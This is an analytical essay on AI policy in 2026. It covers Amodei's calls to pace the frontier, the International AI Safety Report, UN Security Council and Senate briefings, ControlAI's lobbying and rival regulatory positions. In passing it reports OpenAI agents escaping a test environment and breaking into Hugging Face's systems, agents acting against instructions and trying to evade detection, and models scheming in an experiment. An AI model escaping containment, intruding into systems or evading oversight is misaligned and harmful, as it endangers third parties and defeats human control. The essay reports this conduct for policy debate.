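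Very large damage can also outweigh everything else in the calculation. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, said in September that Congress should take seriously even a 1% chance of AI endangering humanity, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS in *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026). In the example, a 1% chance would justify spending $2 billion only if the damage came to about $670 billion. Human extinction is worse than any such figure, so someone who includes it can justify almost any policy at almost any probability. But an opponent can do the same by pointing to a small chance that slowing down would let a dictatorship build superintelligence first. The choice then depends on comparing two small probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

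Shorter forecasts strengthen the case for legislation only up to a point, after which they favour emergency powers or voluntary agreements. If a law takes three years and the danger is five years away, a government can spend two years gathering evidence and still act in time. If the danger is three years away, it has to start now, and if the danger is one year away, an ordinary law will come too late. By September Amodei was arguing that laws take time and that companies should set standards together in the meantime, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

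An early law may also address the wrong problem. Amodei says that if Anthropic gave itself a rigid list of safety requirements for future models, 95% of the effort would very likely go to requirements that mattered little, and the list would miss some of the biggest risks. He says this is why Anthropic mainly supported transparency rules in 2025. He thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules.

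### Reports that leave the probability open

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in February. Drawing on test results and the growth of compute and algorithmic efficiency, the report judged that by 2030 progress could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate sharply if AI began to speed up AI research. It did not recommend particular policies. It described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work and governments that wait may be caught unprepared.

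A range that wide is defensible, and governments that disagree about AI can all accept it, but it also lets a minister quote whichever of the three paths suits the policy already chosen. The report is still enough to justify cheap preparation, because a minister who accepts that continued progress is a serious possibility already puts its probability above the 7% threshold in the example.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, took a narrower approach in its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, reporting its own results by type of risk. For instance, the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete unaided had been doubling roughly every eight months. An official who protects hospitals from hackers can use that figure more easily than a general capability score. But the results covered only what models had already done, so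 anyone planning for 2028 still had to extrapolate.

Careful statements of uncertainty may have little effect on readers. In experiments with policymakers, development practitioners and researchers, the economists Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found that participants gave too little weight to confidence intervals when they updated their beliefs, and that they responded more to good news than to bad. If officials treat AI evidence the same way, they will put too much trust in an estimate of 12 hours with an interval from 5 to 66.

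### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei went beyond urging preparation and called on the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is that earlier in the year OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

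He feared that in six to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gave no probability and didn't explain how he arrived at that timeframe.

Later evidence only partly supports his first reason. METR found a large acceleration at Anthropic, but dated its start to the autumn of 2025, and OpenAI found only a small one in its own models. The Hugging Face incident is better evidence for policymakers in one respect, because it happened outside a laboratory and outsiders investigated it. But a single incident can't show how fast the danger is growing.

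Amodei asked each frontier company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks that "even an extra year or two" spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

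Noah Smith doubts that the extra time would help. On Noahpinion he calculates that halving the pace would delay an intelligence explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, and argues that safety research would fall behind as soon as the explosion began. His objection is strong against a plan that needs safety research to keep up during an explosion, but Amodei's plan depends on what researchers learn before one, when they can still study misbehaving models that can't do much harm. The disagreement depends mainly on how much they could learn in two years, and neither Smith nor Amodei offers an estimate.

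In November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the standards Anthropic wants the industry to copy are "still woefully inadequate".

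The first step has had some effect. Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and, according to Mother Jones, Anthropic said it was giving six METR staff employee-like access. Governments have been slower to take up the second and third.

### The Security Council

On 23 September, four speakers from the AI field briefed the United Nations Security Council. A European diplomat had told Reuters that the main aim was to highlight the practical risks of AI losing control, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. The table draws on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026).

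| Speaker | Main warning or evidence | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Agents had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection | A common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI could move faster than institutions and concentrate power | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Misuse for biological weapons, and loss of control if progress accelerates | A ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and shared testing |
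| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents attacked his company, which used AI to defend itself | More transparency, and open-source models |

The speakers relied on incidents and possible harms far more than on measured trends, and none gave a probability in their reported remarks. Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent". Amodei said AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole "if managed poorly", a condition that makes the statement almost impossible to dispute. Delangue objected to the tone of the debate and said "fear-based narratives" lead to bad decisions.

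The requests were modest compared with the warnings. Sharing incident reports and banning AI-made biological weapons would be worthwhile even if progress stalled, so a government can agree to both without accepting any forecast.

Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, told the UN Security Council that the companies' warnings could not be ignored "because they are right" (FCDO, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's representative said that each state should decide its own controls (尚 and 谭, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026).

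None of this is good evidence that the briefing changed anyone's mind. Britain had set up its AI institute in 2023, and President Trump had rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI the day before the meeting. News reports mention no vote. The United States and China did agree on a channel for reporting AI incidents that week, but they were already discussing one before the Council met, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

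### A closed briefing in Congress

A week earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had invited members of Congress to a private briefing. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, named the speakers as the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and METR's Ajeya Cotra. HuffPost's Greek edition points out that the briefing was not a formal hearing, so there is no transcript or sworn testimony, and outsiders know only what participants told reporters.

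Asked afterwards how long Congress had to act, Hinton said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." As evidence, he said that AI now designs better AI, and that the predicted time to superintelligence had fallen from 30 or 50 years to a few. He called the Hugging Face incident a "little Chernobyl" and said development had to slow down.

Shortening timelines for general AI are weaker evidence than they sound, because researchers read the same charts and one another's predictions, so their forecasts move together. The Metaculus date for general AI also moved later during 2025. Hinton is honest about the uncertainty when he says "maybe", but legislators cannot tell from a deadline of a year which measures would be in time.

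Sanders invited both parties, but Kennedy was the only Republican who came. Afterwards, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren said that only the last few minutes remained to gain meaningful control of AI agents, according to SBS, citing NBC News. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported a week before the briefing that Sanders had already proposed banning superintelligence, so the briefing can't have prompted his bill either.

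The Hugging Face incident is more likely to have changed what Congress was doing. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded with a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Party leaders and committee chairs also returned to older proposals. Kennedy tried to pass a separate "kill switch" bill quickly, but Senator Rand Paul refused the unanimous consent it needed. Ted Cruz, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, said it was still unclear whether the parties could agree.

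### Campaigners who meet lawmakers

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has published the most detailed account of how to persuade lawmakers one at a time. Between late 2024 and May 2025, its adviser Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 members of Britain's parliaments and assemblies. She writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that around 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!"

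Her main talking points don't include a capability trend. She begins with the 2023 statement, signed by Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and she lets the lawmaker read the list of names. She then cites opinion polls, press coverage, and safety rules for bridges, drugs and aircraft. Her evidence about AI itself is an experiment in which models schemed against their instructions. This approach suits a 45-minute meeting, because a lawmaker has to be able to repeat the argument to constituents afterwards. It also means that the lawmakers who sign have mostly accepted other people's judgement of the risk.

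Other campaigners rely on the same kind of evidence. A crib sheet for volunteers, titled *cheat sheet*, recommends quoting an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive of a 10–25% chance of civilisational catastrophe. Axios asks its readers to imagine an aircraft maker's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of planes would end in catastrophe. The comparison is vivid, but engineers estimate crash risk from test data and millions of flights, whereas the figure for AI is one person's judgement.

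García Martínez reports that one in three of the lawmakers she met agreed to support the campaign publicly. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a forum post by members of an allied group, lgonza reports that ControlAI had 125 British signatories by May 2026, and that about 48.5% of politicians who had not supported it before a meeting signed afterwards. The members declare their conflict of interest and let ControlAI comment on a draft.

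Those figures are the best evidence that briefings have changed positions on AI. Anyone can check a public signature, but the number of meetings and the success rate come only from ControlAI and its allies. Lawmakers who accept an invitation are also probably more open to the message than those who decline, so the rate would probably fall if the campaign reached everyone. ControlAI's claim to have briefed over 100 "members of Congress and staff" also needs careful reading, since lgonza's breakdown in May listed 18 members, plus staff from more than 90 offices.

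Signatures have led to some parliamentary action but not yet to a law. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a signatory, proposed an amendment that would let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored it, and ControlAI helped draft it. The House of Commons had not considered it by early May. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and industry in just over a year, and about one between ministers and ControlAI.

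Research outside AI suggests that information can change politicians' votes as well as their statements. In 2008 the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed people in New Mexico about a spending proposal, then sent a randomly chosen half of the state's representatives the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. This supports ControlAI's use of polls, though a district poll about a vote in progress gives a politician a much clearer reason to act than a national poll about AI regulation. Nobody has run a similar experiment on AI briefings.

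### One trend, opposite policies

People who agree that AI will keep improving rapidly still want very different policies, because they add different beliefs to the trend.

| Added belief | Policy | Who argues for it |
|---|---|---|
| The leading country will dominate, and rules would cost America its lead | More data centres and fewer rules | Trump administration |
| Democracies must lead, and their rivals need imported chips | Tighter export controls | Amodei |
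| Tests can find dangerous abilities before release | Audits, and power to block a model | Amodei |
| Nobody can reliably control superintelligence | A ban on developing it | Sanders, ControlAI |

The first two rows show how easily the trend becomes an argument for racing. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a country with a three-year lead has AI that can complete tasks about 500 times as long. A lead therefore seems more valuable, and more dangerous to give up, to people who think AI is improving faster.

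The administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 called for faster permits for data centres and fewer regulations. Trump told the UN in September 2026 that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution", and said of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." He already accepts the advocates' forecast, or something close to it, so a more convincing chart would not persuade him to support a slowdown. Kratsios gave the Council a different reason, that governments can't govern technology they don't understand. He opposed a global regulatory scheme and wanted international bodies to share best practices that help countries build expertise at home, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

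His point is a good argument for more testing, and the administration has accepted some testing already. Amodei says the accord the White House made with AI companies recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord would not stop a company from releasing a model, but the law he proposed in June would let the government block any model that failed tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research.

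At the other extreme, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people who break a ban on superintelligence, according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). A ban that strict depends on knowing which systems it covers, and a court can't use a time horizon or an index score to define superintelligence.

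Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety but also wants to deny it advanced chips, which is an awkward combination. The state-run *Global Times* called his essay an attempt to curb China's AI development, as Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The two aims can be compatible, since rival powers signed arms-control treaties during the Cold War while restricting trade. But each new restriction makes it easier for Beijing to dismiss a call for caution as a way of keeping China behind.

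### Resilience and present harms

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor reject the kind of calculation in the example above. They think nobody can estimate the probabilities well enough to guide policy, and that drastic measures would do serious harm if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. Restricting AI to a few licensed companies, for instance, would concentrate power and leave society dependent on those companies' safeguards. They instead recommend resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand misuse and accidents of any kind, through measures such as stronger cyber defences, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and research that reduces the uncertainty.

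Resilience does well in the two-scenario example because much of it is cheap and useful even if progress stalls. The Hugging Face incident also offers some support for resilience, because limits intended to make AI safer had made it less useful to a defender. Delangue said his company relied on a Chinese model to help fight off OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools restricted what he could do with them.

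Resilience is weaker where attackers have a lasting advantage. A company can patch its software within days, but vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute. Amodei argues that severe biological risks may therefore be much harder to manage than cyber risks. Advocates of resilience and advocates of testing can still agree on many policies, and Miliband asked the Council for both resilience and testing. The two groups disagree mainly about whether a government should be able to stop a model's release.

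Other critics think that warnings about future AI draw attention away from the people AI already harms. When an open letter called for a pause in 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that policymakers should deal with worker exploitation, data taken without consent, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. None of these problems depends on a forecast, so the case for acting on them would be just as strong if AI progress stopped.

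The fear that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms seems exaggerated for the public. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk did not make people less worried about those harms. Legislators may be different, because they have to choose what to spend time on. García Martínez found that British MPs usually have three to five staff, most of whom are busy with constituents' problems, and hardly any of whom have time to research AI.
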